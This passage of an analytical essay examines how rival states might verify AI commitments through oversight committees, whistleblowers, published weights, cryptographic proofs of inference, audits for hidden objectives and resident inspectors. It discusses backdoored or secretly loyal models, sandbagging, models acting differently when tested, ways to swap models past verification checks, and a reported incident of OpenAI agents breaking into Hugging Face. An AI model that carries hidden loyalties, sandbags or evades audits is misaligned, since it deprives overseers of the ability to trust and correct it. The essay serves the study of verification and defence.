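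A state under the same pressure could reason the same way. It might sincerely promise to keep human officers in command of its weapons, then conclude that a rival's faster automated forces had made the promise dangerous. This change of mind would look to the rival much like the first move of a state that had never meant to keep its promise. The Anthropic case also shows that a pledge is weak when its author can amend it alone.

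But the company changed its policy openly, and anyone who had relied on the old promise could find out. An actor making a false promise would more likely leave it in place and break it in secret, and this case is not evidence about that danger. A company also does not command police or run elections, and dropping a promise to pause is not a step towards lock-in. States can also make their promises harder to withdraw by writing them into a constitution that the government cannot amend alone, or by requiring a year's notice of any change. Notice would not stop a determined government, but it would give everyone else a year to react.

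### Legislators and whistleblowers

Voters and foreign governments cannot punish what they never hear about. Legislative oversight gives people who do not owe their jobs to the executive access to some of the state's secrets. A committee can ask which models control weapons, who may change the models' instructions, and where the computing budget went. It can cut off money, call for prosecutions and, in many systems, help remove the government.

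A legislative oversight committee usually learns about secret programmes from the officials who run them, and those officials can leave one out. In the United States, the president may restrict notice of the most sensitive covert actions to eight members of Congress. To find an undisclosed system, a legislature needs its own technical staff and the right to trace spending on chips and electricity. It also depends on other people to make its sanctions effective, so a vote to cut off funds would have no effect if automated forces no longer needed the treasury's money or the army's consent.

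A foreign rival sees even less, because it can't attend closed hearings, but it can watch the opposition. Politicians who would lose most from a permanent ruling party have a strong motive to expose one, so their continued support for a committee's findings is better evidence than a minister's assurance. Their support doesn't rule out a plan to dominate other countries, because government and opposition may both detest the idea of a one-party state and still agree that their country should impose its values on everyone else.

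Whistleblowers could reveal what a committee never asks about. Engineers who train a model on secret instructions, or officers who see its real chain of command, know things that no visitor will find. If each of 50 such people independently had a 2% chance of reporting a lock-in, the chance that at least one would report it is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%. In the earlier example, a 55% chance of detection was enough to deter the faker, even without any damage to the lock-in.

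The calculation depends heavily on its assumptions. If AI systems do most of the work and only 10 people know the secret, the chance falls to about 18%. A faker will also choose those people for their loyalty, so they are not independent. A report also has to reach someone who can act on it. Few states would protect an official who took military secrets straight to a rival, so the rival depends on courts, legislators and journalists inside the country to receive the report and make enough of it public.

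Laws that protect whistleblowers are easy to copy, and a lack of reports could mean either that there is nothing to report or that people are afraid to speak. An official who exposed something embarrassing and kept their job and freedom is a better sign that the protections work. Allowing such disclosures carries some risk even for an honest power, because a channel that reveals a secret loyalty can also leak a weapons design. CSET describes a general tension between transparency used as a signal and norms of privacy and security.

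### Domestic reform as evidence

A stronger argument for domestic measures holds even if nobody punishes a broken promise. A state that cuts its forces is exposed if its rival cheats, but a government that wants independent courts benefits from them whatever its rival does. Such a government can therefore make a large gesture even when trust is very low, and a faker that refuses to follow can no longer use fear of exploitation as an excuse.

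Suppose that a reform is worth 1 to an honest power for its own sake, refusing it is worth −0.1, and exploitation by the rival is worth −0.9. The power's payoff gives weight β to its own preferences and 1 − β to what the rival does. Even if the power is certain that its rival will exploit the opening, it gets β − 0.9(1 − β) from reform and −0.1β from refusal, so reform is better whenever β is above 0.45. For a cut in forces, β may be close to 0, and the honest power holds back. For a court reform, β might be 0.8, which gives 0.62 for reform and −0.08 for refusal.

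Mikhail Gorbachev's early reforms are the best-known example. Between 1985 and 1987 he freed dissidents from internal exile, made it easier for persecuted Soviet Jews to emigrate and began to open up public debate. Western trust in Soviet intentions grew, but he was also pursuing arms control in those years, so the reforms don't explain all of the increase.

Domestic conduct is usually weak evidence of foreign aims, since a government can respect its courts and still want its neighbour's territory. Observers also disagree about what is reassuring. American officials warmed to Egypt's President Nasser after he cracked down on Egyptian Communists in 1958, although this was not a liberal reform. Domestic conduct is much more closely connected to lock-in, because whether a country's values can still change is largely a domestic question. Reform is therefore the most direct evidence available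 against institutional entrenchment.

In the case of the self-appointing council, an honest power could let an elected legislature choose the council, allow courts to cancel its orders, and make its authority expire every two years. A faker that did the same would be dismantling its own lock-in. In the earlier worked example, a measure that cost 8 and had a 30% chance of exposing a faker had to destroy at least 10 of the lock-in's value to deter it. If the reform costs only 2, it has to destroy at least 16. A low-cost reform therefore deters fakers only if it seriously damages the lock-in, which a new advisory board would not do.

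A government that is faking its commitments will look for reforms that change the constitution on paper but leave real power where it was. It has the most reason to do this when its rival is close to trusting it, because one more gesture may then get it everything it wants. The rival should give little weight to the text of a reform until the leadership has lost a dispute under it, for instance when a court overturns an important order or the legislature removes a council member the leadership wanted to keep.

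Staging defeats in court or at the polls used to be dangerous for a regime, because officials given real power may use it. Gorbachev's reforms went well beyond what he had intended, and the Communist Party lost power. A regime that was only pretending to accept limits could safely lose a court case or even an election if its army would obey it whatever the result, because it could then take back control. The most important reform is therefore the one that decides who can order the army's AI systems to stand down, and whether the leadership can stop them from obeying.

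## Publishing model weights

Whether an army's AI systems would obey an order to stand down depends partly on the systems themselves, and a rival can learn little about them from a law or a written specification. The rival could learn more if the government published the models' weights. This practice, known as open weights, lets anyone run, study and modify a model. It is the most generous disclosure a state can make about a single model, but it reveals nothing about any other models the state may have.

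### What the weights show and what they leave out

A rival that has the weights can run the model on its own computers, where the publisher cannot watch or stop its tests. It can simulate a coup in thousands of conversations and compare how the model responds to the same order from the ruling party and from the opposition. It can fine-tune the model (train it a little further) to see whether behaviour that the publisher suppressed comes back. It can also record the model's activations, the numbers the model computes while producing each answer, and search them for signs of aims that are not apparent from its answers.

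Publication usually leaves out the training data, which may be the best place to look for a planted loyalty. It also leaves out other parts of the working system, such as the standing instructions that a ministry puts before every conversation. A government could write a partisan order there and keep the weights impartial. Published weights also would not reveal institutional entrenchment, which lies outside the models.

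Even a complete inspection of a published model may not reveal what its owner did beforehand. *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios*, an essay on how AI systems might come to trust one another, points out that a system could secretly change something in its surroundings before making itself transparent. A state could likewise use a disloyal model to write the software for its military command network, then retire that model and publish a clean one.

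Publishing a model's weights does not show that the government's own machines run that model. Patell and Guest note that anyone with the weights can easily undo the training that makes a model refuse certain requests. A state could therefore publish a model that refuses to help with a coup and keep a copy that would help.

### Matching the published model to the one in use

Cryptography offers a partial way to check which model a government runs. The government first passes the weights through a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short string of characters. Changing a single weight changes the string, and nobody knows a practical way to make a different file that produces the same string. The government then announces the string, which commits it to those weights.

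A commitment can also tie each part of a computation to the committed model. *NanoZK* (2026) hashes the weights piece by piece and then hashes the hashes, until a single hash represents the whole model. A proof about one layer (one stage of the model's computation) can then show that the layer's weights belong to the committed model. Each proof must also start from the values the previous proof ended with, which prevents a cheater from switching models partway through an answer.

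The government still has to show that its answers came from the committed weights. Suppose a ministry logs every prompt and answer, along with the random seed, the number that fixes the element of chance in the model's choice of words. It commits to the log too, so that it cannot rewrite entries later. The rival then picks entries at random and reruns them on the published weights. Baker and colleagues propose this check for declared uses of AI in general.

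Even an honest re-run will not match the log exactly, because computers round numbers slightly differently depending on the chip and on what else they are processing. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in which 1,000 runs of one model on the same prompt produced 80 different outputs. Its method compares each token (a word or part of a word) in the log with the token that a trusted copy of the model would choose from the same seed. Honest runs agree on more than 98% of tokens, and where they disagree, the two tokens usually scored almost equally. A wrongly configured model disagrees more often or by a wider margin. Another version of the method compares compressed records of the model's activations.

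Both versions require the prompts as well as the weights, and no government would give a rival its defence ministry's prompts. A zero-knowledge proof avoids this problem. It can convince a checker, without revealing the weights or any hidden instructions, that the committed weights produced an answer. But these proofs are slow to produce. Karvonen and colleagues report an estimate that zkLLM, a system from 2024, would take about 18 days to prove 2,000 tokens from a model with 13 billion parameters, on top of 23 days to prepare the commitments.

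Newer systems save time by checking only part of the computation. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a protocol that opens the values along a path through the network instead of proving every step. The system in *FlashProve-Next*, a preprint by a single independent researcher (Song, 2026), proves a random sample of the computation.

| Check | What the checker needs | What it covers or detects | Cost |
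|---|---|---|---|
| Karvonen and colleagues, comparing tokens | Weights, prompts and seeds | Detects weights compressed to 4 bits almost perfectly within 300 tokens; subtler changes can take 1,000 to 5,000 | Nothing extra for the government; a re-run for the checker |
| Karvonen and colleagues, comparing activations | Weights, prompts and a compressed record of activations | Detects the same compression within 2 tokens | A few extra bytes per token, plus the re-run |
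| zkLLM | A commitment to the weights | Covers the whole computation | 388 seconds to prove and 2.4 seconds to check, for a 7-billion-parameter model |
| *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* | A commitment, though each proof reveals some weights | Covers a path through the network | 5.8 milliseconds to commit to the computation and 12 to check, with proofs of about 3.4 megabytes |
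| Song | A commitment | By default, detects answers in which at least half the computation or half the tokens break the rules | 450 seconds to prove, for a 0.6-billion-parameter model; about 10 milliseconds to check |

These methods were developed for a commercial problem: a company may charge for one model and secretly serve a cheaper one. Song chose the default threshold to catch this, because serving a cheaper model makes most of the computation in an answer wrong. At that threshold, a provider could replace just under half the tokens in every answer and still pass. Lowering the threshold to a tenth raises the number of samples from 315 to 2,073 and the work of proof about 6.6 times. Even that may be too lax for a rival state, since changing a few words in a military order could be enough to do harm.

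Karvonen and colleagues tested their method on compressed models, wrong settings and simulated bugs, but not on a disloyal model substituted for a loyal one. Such a swap could be hard to notice in ordinary use. Lamerton and Roger trained their disloyal models to stay close to the originals in everyday conversation, and a standard measure of the difference was less than 0.006 per token, where 0 means identical predictions. Comparing activations would probably reveal more, because further training can change them even where the words stay the same.

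Random checks also tend to miss rare events. If a disloyal model writes one answer in 1,000, a sample of 1,000 log entries has a 63% chance of including at least one of them. If it writes one in a million, the chance is about 0.1%. A government planning a single seizure of power needs very few disloyal answers, and it could keep those out of the log. A zero-knowledge proof doesn't solve this either. Song explains that it shows the provider holds a valid record of the computation, but not which machine did the work. A ministry could run the published model to produce its proofs while acting on the output of a different model.

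### Checking the training record

A planted loyalty has to enter the model somehow, so a reliable record of training could reveal one that a log of the model's answers does not. Baker and colleagues suggest that a verifier randomly pick two neighbouring checkpoints (snapshots of the model saved during training) and repeat the training between them. If the result matches the later checkpoint, the declared data and code probably produced it.

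A cheat could try to get around this by hiding the finished weights inside the "data" and writing code that copies them into place. Putting the data in random order makes some of these tricks harder, but it does not work when the model generates its own data during training, as in some forms of reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error).

Proving a whole training run in zero knowledge remains impractical. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier system that needed about 15 minutes to prove a single training step for a small image classifier. With the paper's own method, the trainer proves only the finished model's score on test texts. The trainer commits to the weights before the auditor chooses the texts, so the trainer cannot adjust the model to suit the test. For a 13-billion-parameter model, the main operations took 131 seconds to prove and less than half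 a second to verify.

A rival could use this to test a model it never sees, for instance by comparing the model's scores on orders attributed to the government and to the opposition. But the test would cover only the texts the rival thought to include, so the rival would miss any loyalty those texts did not trigger. It would also learn nothing about what the model was trained on.

### How likely an audit is to find a hidden objective

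Even if the published model is the one in use, the rival still has to find any aim that the publisher has hidden in it. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, Marks and colleagues (2025) trained a model to exploit known flaws in the automated systems that score answers during training, and to conceal that it was doing so. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective. The three teams that had the weights and the training data found it. The fourth, which could only question the model and had no access to the data, did not.

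This is encouraging, but the successful teams had more than publication normally provides. Lamerton and Roger's results suggest how much access to the training data can help. They questioned their disloyal models with five techniques, and none exposed the loyalty until the auditors knew which politician the models favoured. Even then, no technique succeeded in more than 17% of attempts. They also had another AI model rate how suspicious samples of the training data were. When 12.5% of the data was planted, five of the seven samples rated most suspicious were planted. When about 3% was planted, one of three was. The numbers are tiny, and a skilled attacker might disguise the data, but one suspicious document is enough to start an investigation.

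A rival state would at least have a short list of likely beneficiaries, beginning with the ruling party. It could also automate the search. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) replaced the human teams with an AI agent, which investigated 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. One behaviour was a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. All 56 models had extra training against revealing their hidden behaviour. The agent made ten guesses after each investigation, and the researchers counted a success if any guess was right.

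The agent succeeded in 35.5% of attempts with ordinary conversation alone and in 58% with the best tool, which wrote many varied openings and had the model continue each one as plain text, outside the usual conversation format. Tools for reading the model's internals helped on some models but did worse overall than the best forms of questioning. On the group that was hardest to audit, the success rate averaged 22% across all the tools.

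A determined state could probably do better than this agent, which ran on a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5. But Sheshadri and colleagues planted each behaviour with brief extra training, which may leave clearer traces than an aim that developed throughout training. Their scoring was also generous, since an agent that is right once in ten guesses has made nine mistaken accusations.

Mistaken accusations could take away an honest power's reason to publish anything. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), a study led by the UK AI Security Institute, gave auditors five models. Two were sandbagging, which means that they performed worse on tests than they could. The other three were innocent but had odd habits meant to confuse the auditors. After spending up to 160 person-hours questioning the models and examining their activations, the auditors classified only one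 correctly, missing one sandbagger and accusing all three innocent models. With up to 80 more hours and permission to train the models, they classified two correctly.

Training on a single example of a correct answer restored the sandbagging models' full performance, though it sometimes improved the innocent models too. Removing the behaviour was therefore easier than proving it was there. A secret loyalty might be harder to remove, because writing the right example requires knowing what triggers the loyalty. A rival that retrains a published model also changes only its own copy. The government's copy stays loyal, so publication can expose a lock-in but does not weaken it.

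Models may also behave differently when they detect a test, and Taylor and colleagues cite evidence that leading models can already do this. A rival with the weights can make its tests more realistic than a questionnaire, but it has never seen the government's real messages. A government could also train a model to act on its loyalty only when a message carries a secret code, and cryptographers have shown that such a trigger can remain hidden through any feasible amount of questioning.

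In the earlier worked example, a 55% chance of detection was just enough to deter a faker. The best tool in *AuditBench* barely exceeds that, and the results on the hardest models fall far below it. The chance of detection grows over time, though, because nobody can recall published weights and researchers can test them again with every new method. A government that hides a loyalty in a model it publishes today is betting that no method developed in the next decade will find the loyalty, or that the government will be too strong to punish by then.

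### What publication costs each type

The country with the most capable model gives up far more by publishing its weights than a country that is catching up, because its rivals gain the product of its research and computing budget, while the leader already has a better model than any follower could publish. How much the leader gives up depends on how far open models lag behind the most capable ones. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, put the average lag at about three months in late 2025. With a lag that short, a leader that published its newest model would lose a brief but valuable lead, and one that waited a few months would lose little.

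Many of today's publishers of model weights are companies with commercial reasons to publish. Open models attract developers, put pressure on competitors that charge for access, and can bring in customers for other products. Alibaba, for example, publishes many of its Qwen models and sells the cloud computing to run them. A government that cites its companies' open models as proof of good faith is taking credit for something the companies would probably have done anyway.

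In the worked example, trust was worth 10 to an honest power and 30 to a faker. If a follower loses 1 by publishing, both types will publish unless the faker fears an audit, so the rival learns almost nothing from publication alone. If a leader loses 15, an honest one will refuse, but a faker that expects to escape detection will still gain by publishing. The rival would therefore be wrong to find the larger sacrifice more reassuring.

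An honest leader that publishes its best model loses its lead. A faker with an undisclosed system may not make that sacrifice, because it can publish its second-best model and keep the better one secret. A faker with a hidden objective might even profit from publication, if foreign companies and ministries adopted a model that quietly favoured the faker.

A leader that publishes its model's weights can still reassure a rival, because a rival with the same model has less reason to fear that the leader will overpower it. This reassurance comes from the change in the balance of power, so it does not depend on the leader's honesty. It fades when the leader trains a better model, and it is weaker from the start if the leader has many more chips to run copies on.

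Publishing model weights works as a signal mainly because it creates a risk of exposure, and an honest power can take that risk without giving away its newest work. Governments often keep software for years after better versions appear. A two-year-old model has little commercial value, but auditing its weights is useful if the tax office or the police still rely on it.

### Showing the weights without publishing them

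The most serious objection to publication is that it gives dangerous capabilities to everyone. A model that can help design a vaccine might also help design a pathogen, and users can easily remove any safeguards that the publisher trained into it. If a terrorist group downloads the weights, the publisher cannot get them back. Much of this harm would fall on third countries. That also makes publication a poor signal, because a faker may care no more about those countries than an honest power does. An honest power could reasonably refuse to publish because of the danger alone.

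A power can reassure a rival without publishing the weights. The rival's experts could examine them in a guarded facility and leave without a copy. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) suggests using trusted execution environments, protected areas of a chip that run only code both sides have approved. These would hide the examiners' tests from the host and prevent the examiners from taking the weights. They could also confirm that the examined model is the same as the one in use.

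Scher and Thiergart expect basic versions of this soon but warn that existing chips may not withstand an attack by a well-funded state. Song adds that such hardware requires everyone to trust its manufacturer, which is awkward when the manufacturer is based in one of the rival countries. A data centre that both sides trust would be a stronger arrangement, but it would take years to develop and require much cooperation between powers that suspect each other of cheating.

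Restricted access lacks some of the advantages of publication. The experts have limited time, and they cannot return with a better method unless the host lets them back in. Other countries have to trust their findings. But the host can show the experts things it would never publish, including training data, which the successful teams had in the experiment by Marks and colleagues. Restricted access also costs a leader much less than publication. An honest leader that would refuse to publish at a cost of 15 might accept an examination at a cost of 5, provided that the facility prevents theft.

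A government could give up even less by publishing hashes of its important models now and letting experts see the weights in two years, when they would be worth less to a thief. If the experts then found a planted loyalty, the government could not claim they had examined the wrong file, because the hash would match. But the delay would also give a dishonest government two years to entrench itself, and the hashes would cover only the models the government had chosen to list.

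## Inspectors with standing access

Inspectors with standing access live beside a site or can enter it on demand, and they look at the chips, records and staff around a model as well as the model itself. Experts who examine a model in a guarded room see only what the host has chosen to list, and only during their visit. Standing access is one of the most demanding measures for an honest power, but a dishonest one would have to keep up its deception every day in front of people who gradually learn how the site normally runs.

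### What the inspectors would do

Inspectors would first count the AI chips. According to Scher and Thiergart, they could start immediately by visiting each declared data centre, counting its chips and setting up cameras to make sure that none leave. To know how many chips there should be, the inspectors would also need sales records from the few companies that make them. Suppose a country has bought 200,000 chips and scrapped 5,000, but the inspectors find only 185,000. The missing 10,000 could be in a warehouse or running at an undeclared site. A gap of this size matters because, according to Scher and Thiergart, 5,000 chips could contribute to a large training run spread over several sites.

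The inspectors would then work out what the counted chips had been doing, a step Scher and Thiergart call compute accounting. A site with 100,000 chips has 72 million chip-hours available in 30 days. Suppose the operator's records show 66 million hours of declared work and 4 million hours of idle time, leaving 2 million unexplained. If a forbidden training run would take 20 million hours, the unexplained hours are too few for one that month, but the same gap every month would add up to 24 million hours in a year, which is enough.

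An operator could hide a secret run by overstating how much computing its declared runs used. Baker and colleagues therefore propose power meters and other sensors, which would give inspectors their own estimate of the total. Scher and Thiergart doubt that inspectors can tell kinds of work apart from power readings alone when a state is trying to deceive them, though they think it might be possible if inspectors could see the code for a while.

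Compute accounting is much better at finding an undisclosed system than a hidden objective. Training a large model from scratch takes many chip-hours, but a state can plant a loyalty in an existing model with a little extra training, which could easily go unnoticed among the unexplained 2 million chip-hours.

To catch that, inspectors would have to repeat randomly chosen parts of the declared work and compare the results. Inspectors who live at the site can record a hash of each saved snapshot on the day the operator makes it, so the operator cannot invent a cleaner history later. But neither side will trust the other's computers to repeat the work. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) proposes building a data centre that both sides have verified and putting special-purpose checking hardware at ordinary sites.

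Interviews need no new technology. Inspectors could ask engineers separately what they worked on last month, then compare the answers with one another and with the records. They could also ask officers who can order the army's AI systems to stand down, which makes interviews one of the few tools that might reveal institutional entrenchment. Scher and Thiergart expect interviews to be effective. Baker and colleagues are less sure, because success depends on how well the people who know the secret can lie. They say better lie detectors might help but warn that governments could abuse them.

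Inspectors would also struggle to read everything. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026, three outside researchers spent a total of six days at OpenAI. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that they had so much material to review that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgment they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's. Resident inspectors would have more time but also far more records, and they could hardly let the host's own models read them.

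Finally, inspectors would follow up signs of undeclared sites, such as missing chips, an unexplained power line in a satellite image or an engineer's mention of a building that is not on the list. National intelligence agencies would supply many of these leads. Visiting the sites is harder because *Verification methods for international AI agreements* classes on-site inspection as an access-dependent method, which needs the approval of the state under suspicion. An agreement can discourage refusal. Baker and colleagues suggest treating a refusal as a breach of procedure, whatever the site contains, and note that in nuclear non-proliferation others may presume that a state which will not cooperate has something to hide.

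### How much of this is ready

| Task | Could it start now? | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Counting chips and installing cameras | Yes, according to Scher and Thiergart | Permission to enter, and a way to stop chip smuggling |
| Interviews and whistleblower programmes | Yes, with little preparation, according to Baker and colleagues | Evidence that they work when the people involved are loyal to the faker |
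| Checking computing records with sensors | Not reliably | Suitable sensors, tamper-proof enclosures and good estimates of how much power a given job should use |
| Repeating samples of declared work | Not reliably | A computing site that both sides trust, and tests for data and code designed to fool the check |
| Finding undeclared sites | Only in part | A dependable way to detect hidden data centres, which Scher and Thiergart think may be difficult |

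Harack and colleagues judge that rules on data-centre computing are unverifiable today but would be verifiable after five years of serious effort. Their assumptions are deliberately pessimistic. They assume, for example, that a state can split its training among many small data centres and that armies and intelligence agencies will use AI for their most secret work. The five years run from when governments start the effort, not from the estimate's publication.

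Their estimate for AI-enabled weapons is much worse. They rate the verifiability of rules on these weapons as "very limited" now and only "limited" after five years, because the devices move around and armies will not let outsiders examine them closely. A regime that wants to keep power permanently would rely heavily on these weapons. Inspectors may therefore be able to determine with some confidence what a country trained long before they can predict what its drones will do in a coup.

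### Why standing access is harder on a faker

Before one agreed visit, a faker can move equipment, coach the staff and rehearse. It has to deceive the visitors for only a few days, and only the people on duty need to know what to hide. If the inspectors never leave, every shift needs a cover story, and so do the electricians and the clerks who file the records. As in the earlier whistleblower example, the more people who know the secret, the more likely one of them is to report it.

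Repeated checks also add up. Suppose inspectors carry out one thorough check a month, and each has a 5% chance of exposing the lock-in. If q is the chance that one check succeeds, the chance that at least one of n independent checks does is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ.

For 12 checks this is 1 − 0.95¹², or about 46%. After two years it is about 71%.

A faker in the earlier worked example needed to face a 55% chance of detection before it would give up, if the measure did no damage to the lock-in. Monthly checks reach that level only after 16 months. But keeping up the pretence also costs the faker something, and an honest power has no such expense. Call this cost C and add it to the faker's losses, so that the measure deters it if

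(1 − q)B_F ≤ K + qP + D + C,

where q is now the chance of detection over the whole period. With the old values and a 46% chance of detection, the faker expects to gain 16.2 from trust and to lose 12.6 plus C. A concealment cost of 4 is therefore enough to deter it within the first year.

But the 46% figure assumes that the twelve checks are independent, and they would all fail together if the locked-in system ran at a site the inspectors never visit. If a rival thinks there is a 60% chance that a faker would use such a site, the chance of detection in the first year falls from 46% to about 18%, and it cannot exceed 40%, however long the inspectors stay.

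Inspectors would do better to use half their checks to look for undeclared sites, even if each of those checks had only a 3% chance of success. Over five years, 60 checks of the declared sites would expose the faker about 38% of the time, while 30 checks of each kind would expose it about 67% of the time. Checks of sales records, electricity use and staff stories are likely to miss different things, so a varied programme is more useful than repeating the same inspection.

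False alarms also accumulate. If each monthly check wrongly casts suspicion on an honest power 2% of the time, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is about 22%, more than twice the risk the honest power in the earlier example would accept. Living at the site helps here too, because an inspector can ask the engineers about an odd electricity reading the next day, while a visiting team might have to raise it in a report from abroad.

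Standing access protects better against later entrenchment than any of the disclosures discussed so far. A state that decides in year six to lock in its values must either do it in front of the inspectors or expel them, and expelling them would warn other states. The warning helps only if those states act on it. North Korea expelled International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspectors in December 2002 and tested a nuclear weapon in October 2006. Other states had almost four years to stop it and failed. A state with a growing lead in AI might give them much less time.

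### What inspectors might take away with them

Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), offer the most serious argument against letting a rival's inspectors in. They argue that states so often pay for arms races they could avoid by agreement because monitoring that reveals enough to show a state is complying may also reveal enough to endanger its security. To confirm that a country has only 100 missiles, for instance, inspectors may have to learn where all 100 are, and an enemy who knows that can try to destroy them in a first strike. If no level of access is both enough to verify an agreement and safe for the inspected state, there will be no agreement. Coe and Vaynman find this problem in the great-power rivalries between the world wars and in the superpower rivalry of the Cold War.

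AI makes the danger greater in one respect, because a spy could walk out with a copy of a model's weights but not with a missile. Inspectors would also learn how to sabotage a site. In October 2026, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research had spent three weeks attacking the system OpenAI uses to monitor its AI agents. They found several new weaknesses and told the company. An inspector from a rival state who found the same weaknesses would have good reason to tell only his own government.

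The worked example shows how few inspection arrangements may both deter a faker and be acceptable to an honest power. The honest power accepts no measure that costs it more than 10. With a penalty of 10, no concealment cost and no damage to the lock-in, a measure deters the faker only if the chance of detection, q, is at least (30 − K)/40, where K is the measure's cost. Suppose full access costs 4 in money and disruption and carries a 15% chance of a theft that would cost 60. The total expected cost is 13, so the honest power refuses. Confining the inspectors to fewer rooms might lower the chance of theft to 5% and the total to 7, but the inspectors would then need a 57.5% chance of detection with much less to inspect.

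The argument shows that some agreements are impossible with given methods of inspection, but better methods can make them possible. Harack and colleagues point out that new ways of verifying missiles widened the options for arms control towards the end of the Cold War. In *AI Verification*, Harack (2026) argues that new tools could likewise make AI agreements credible without forcing states or companies to expose their secrets.

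Managed access is the oldest of the possible remedies. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, a member can demand a surprise inspection of a suspect site, and the host may protect unrelated secrets by removing papers, covering equipment and logging off computers. Inspectors may also choose rooms at random instead of seeing all of them. At an AI site, the host could switch off screens that show customer data and cover racks that belong to another programme. But a cheating host would cover whatever it most wanted to hide, so the rules need to let inspectors choose where to go and make the host explain each thing it covers or offer another way to check it. Nobody knows how well this works between enemies, because no state demanded such an inspection in the convention's first 25 years.

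An information barrier is a machine that checks something secret for inspectors without revealing it to them. Nuclear laboratories have built devices that measure a warhead and show only a green or red light, so that inspectors learn whether it matches the declaration but nothing about its design. Trusted execution environments could do the same for AI. The host would worry that they leaked secrets, and the inspectors would worry that someone had rigged them to show green. Building them together helps with both worries, which is one reason Harack and colleagues want a jointly verified data centre. Deciding what to measure is harder. Physicists can state what a detector should register from a plutonium warhead, but nobody can yet write a test that shows a green light only when a model has no secret loyalty.

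A third country or an international agency could supply inspectors with less reason to steal secrets, but the secrets they learned would still make them targets for thieves. METR reported in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models earlier that year and had later probed its public systems, though it believed they had reached nothing sensitive. Each rival would also need to be sure the other had not recruited the inspectors. Few people outside the leading AI countries have the skills for the job, so a neutral agency would probably have to hire from the countries it inspects.

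### Precedents from arms control

Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, signed in December 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union let each other's inspectors stay at their missile plants without showing them how the missiles worked. The treaty banned ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The Americans were particularly worried about the Votkinsk plant, some 1,000 kilometres east of Moscow, because it had assembled the banned SS-20 and still made the permitted SS-25. The first stages of the two missiles looked much alike from outside.

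From July 1988 until the end of May 2001, up to 30 American inspectors lived at Votkinsk, and the Soviets (later the Russians) could station the same number at a plant in Magna, Utah, that had made rocket motors for the banned Pershing II. The inspectors watched the gates and patrolled the perimeter but did not enter the workshops. They could measure any vehicle large enough to carry a missile, and at Votkinsk they could look inside a limited number of missile canisters each year.

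This eased Coe and Vaynman's problem because a finished missile is too big to leave except by a guarded gate. Inspectors could check the one thing that mattered without learning much about how either side built its rockets. AI chips are physical objects too, so inspectors could watch the gates of chip factories and data centres in much the same way. But model weights can leave through a cable, and an inspector at the gate cannot tell whether the model inside is loyal to a party.

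Like any check on known sites, portal monitoring could also miss violations elsewhere. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of having tested a banned cruise missile, and in 2019 left the treaty over it. The treaty's inspectors had left in 2001, but a longer stay at Votkinsk would not have revealed the missile, because a different design bureau, in Yekaterinburg, had developed it.

Argentina and Brazil gave each other greater access to their nuclear plants. Both had built uranium enrichment plants outside international safeguards, and each suspected the other of wanting a bomb. In July 1991 they agreed to use nuclear energy only for peaceful purposes and created a joint agency, the ABACC, to account for nuclear material. Inspectors from each country check the other's plants, and their work covers all nuclear material in both countries rather than a few named sites. An agreement with the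 IAEA, signed in December 1991 and in force since March 1994, added international inspectors.

The arrangement gives the job to people with both the expertise and the motive to inspect thoroughly. It has also survived a dispute over secrecy. In 2004 Brazil kept its centrifuges at Resende behind panels and refused to let the IAEA see them in full. The two sides agreed on a limited view that still let inspectors account for the uranium going in and coming out. An AI inspector might similarly account for chip-hours without seeing a model's design.

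However, the agency came after years of improving relations. Civilian governments had already replaced the military regimes in both countries, and their presidents had visited each other's sensitive plants. Inspection probably helped an existing reconciliation last, which is easier than starting one. Nuclear accountants can also judge how large a discrepancy to tolerate because they know roughly how much material a bomb requires, but nobody knows the equivalent figure for lock-in.

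### Outside evaluators inside AI companies

Two American AI companies began a smaller experiment in standing access in 2026. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for outside evaluators to work inside the companies, and Anthropic committed to this. OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to match the commitment. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi describes Altman's pledge as one of "employee-level access".

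The companies then negotiated over what the evaluators could publish. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, both companies were still seeking strict editorial control on 5 October. They feared that evaluators would carry secrets to competitors, and the measures under discussion included having employees watch the evaluators work and barring them from serving at two companies at once. Anthropic said this did not describe all its discussions, and OpenAI denied wanting to approve the full text of reports. These measures are managed access rules for evaluators the companies had invited.

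By 15 October, six METR employees had offices and company computers at Anthropic, with access roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that they still could not see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, but it can demand redactions in narrow categories, and METR can object publicly without revealing what was removed. Evaluators at the lowest of Anthropic's three levels of access need permission to publish. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* adds that even METR's other staff who work with Anthropic cannot see the six employees' work.

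METR published its first results on 5 November. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's models in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. The evaluators could therefore disagree with their host in public, but readers could not see much of the reasoning. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

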